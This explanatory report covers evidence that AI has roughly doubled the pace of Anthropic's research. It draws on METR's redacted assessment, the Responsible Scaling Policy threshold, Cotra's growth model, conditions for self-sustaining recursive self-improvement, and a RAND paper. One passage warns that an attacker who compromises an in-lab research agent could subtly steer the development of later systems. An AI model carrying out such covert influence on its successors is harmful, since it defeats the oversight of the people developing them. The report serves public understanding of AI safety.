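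METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this substantially uncertain. In Rodriguez's summary of the argument, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025 but can't explain why it has lasted. This reasoning by elimination is weaker than a direct comparison of similar teams working with and without AI. Better evidence may exist, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent.

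METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

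Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe the rate was about two, but some disagreement remained. The estimate could be too high because AECI favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. It could be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further and AECI has at times grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.

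Anthropic had mixed incentives. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress can attract investors. But a doubling due to AI would cross a threshold in the company's own safety policy.

### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The July 2026 version sets two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research, rather than more compute or other inputs. Rodriguez reports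 that by the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model, estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi.

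METR and Anthropic measured different things. METR's estimate of two includes every cause of faster progress, applies to well-specified tasks, and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's September finding concerns only the speedup due to AI and whether it has been sustained.

METR and Anthropic can both be right. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8. METR's central guess therefore implies that AI contributed slightly less than a doubling, as Anthropic found.

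Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, still concludes that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. As she describes the policy, AI must be a plausible cause of the doubling but need not account for all of it. METR's estimate would meet that standard if progress on well-specified tasks counts as progress overall, which is the most doubtful step in her argument. Her baseline also differs, because the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much may be higher than an average over 19 months.

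In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic has since written in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

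### How much faster the researchers would have to be

For overall progress to double, researchers would have to get far more than twice as much done, because their work is only one of the inputs. Cotra estimates how much with a simple model. She measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by a factor A for better algorithms. The growth rates of the two parts add up:

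g = g_A + g_C.

Suppose algorithms and compute each contribute 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total to 4 requires the contribution from algorithms to triple, from 1 to 3. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because AI may not account for the whole acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

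Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and the compute for experiments E matter about equally, so that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(L × E).

Doubling that speed without extra compute for experiments takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now have to be about ten times as effective as they would be without AI.

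Anthropic's employees give a similar figure. According to The Indian Express, those using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds this matches her estimate of ten surprisingly well, but the 12 comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and the ten depends on how much weight the formula gives to labour. If algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast, researchers need to be about 4 times as effective when labour has a weight of two-thirds, and about 16 times as effective when it has a weight of one-third.

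### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A faster rate of progress is not necessarily a rate that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues examined in September 2026 whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. The condition is easy to write down in a simplified form. Suppose each new model multiplies research labour by m, labour has the weight α in the speed of research, and the next improvement of the same size takes d times as much research as the last. Then

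time for next improvement = (d / m^α) × time for last improvement.

If m^α is larger than d, the factor by which the research needed grows with each improvement, each improvement arrives sooner than the one before. For example, if each AI model doubles research labour (m = 2) and α is one half, as in Cotra's model, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.41 with each model. If the first improvement took 12 months and each one takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, the next two take about 11.0 and 10.1 months. With the same doubling of labour but 1.6 times as much research for each improvement, the next two take 13.6 and 15.4 months, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

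There is little public evidence about how quickly improvements are getting harder to find. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, so it considers faster acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

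Cotra nonetheless writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year, and thezvi writes that by similar reasoning full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The published AECI result only weakly supports such forecasts, because it compares the average rate of progress before October 2025 with the average rate after. If the rate doubled once and then stayed constant, Anthropic would keep making two years' worth of its earlier progress every year.

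Cotra's partial answer is that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because ideas get harder to find. That follows from her model, but it explains how a twofold speed-up could last, not why it should become fourfold. Several further increases in the growth rate would be much better evidence of compounding. However, forecasters have also been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

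### Research agendas and successors

A RAND paper published in October 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The finding covers only disclosed systems, and the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The last figure would be a much better measure of how much of the research AI is doing than the share of merged code is.

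AI research agents inside a laboratory can create a security problem even when humans set the agenda, because the agents have access to the laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence the development of later systems.

METR's November assessment is the most detailed later disclosure, and it does not contradict RAND's finding. Staff told METR that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. According to McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its threshold.

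On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) linked to a TechCrunch story headlined that Anthropic "warns that it's very close to RSI capability". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and "very close" means that Anthropic does not yet have the capability. Rachel Steratore, a RAND researcher, told Marketplace that now is the time to prepare.
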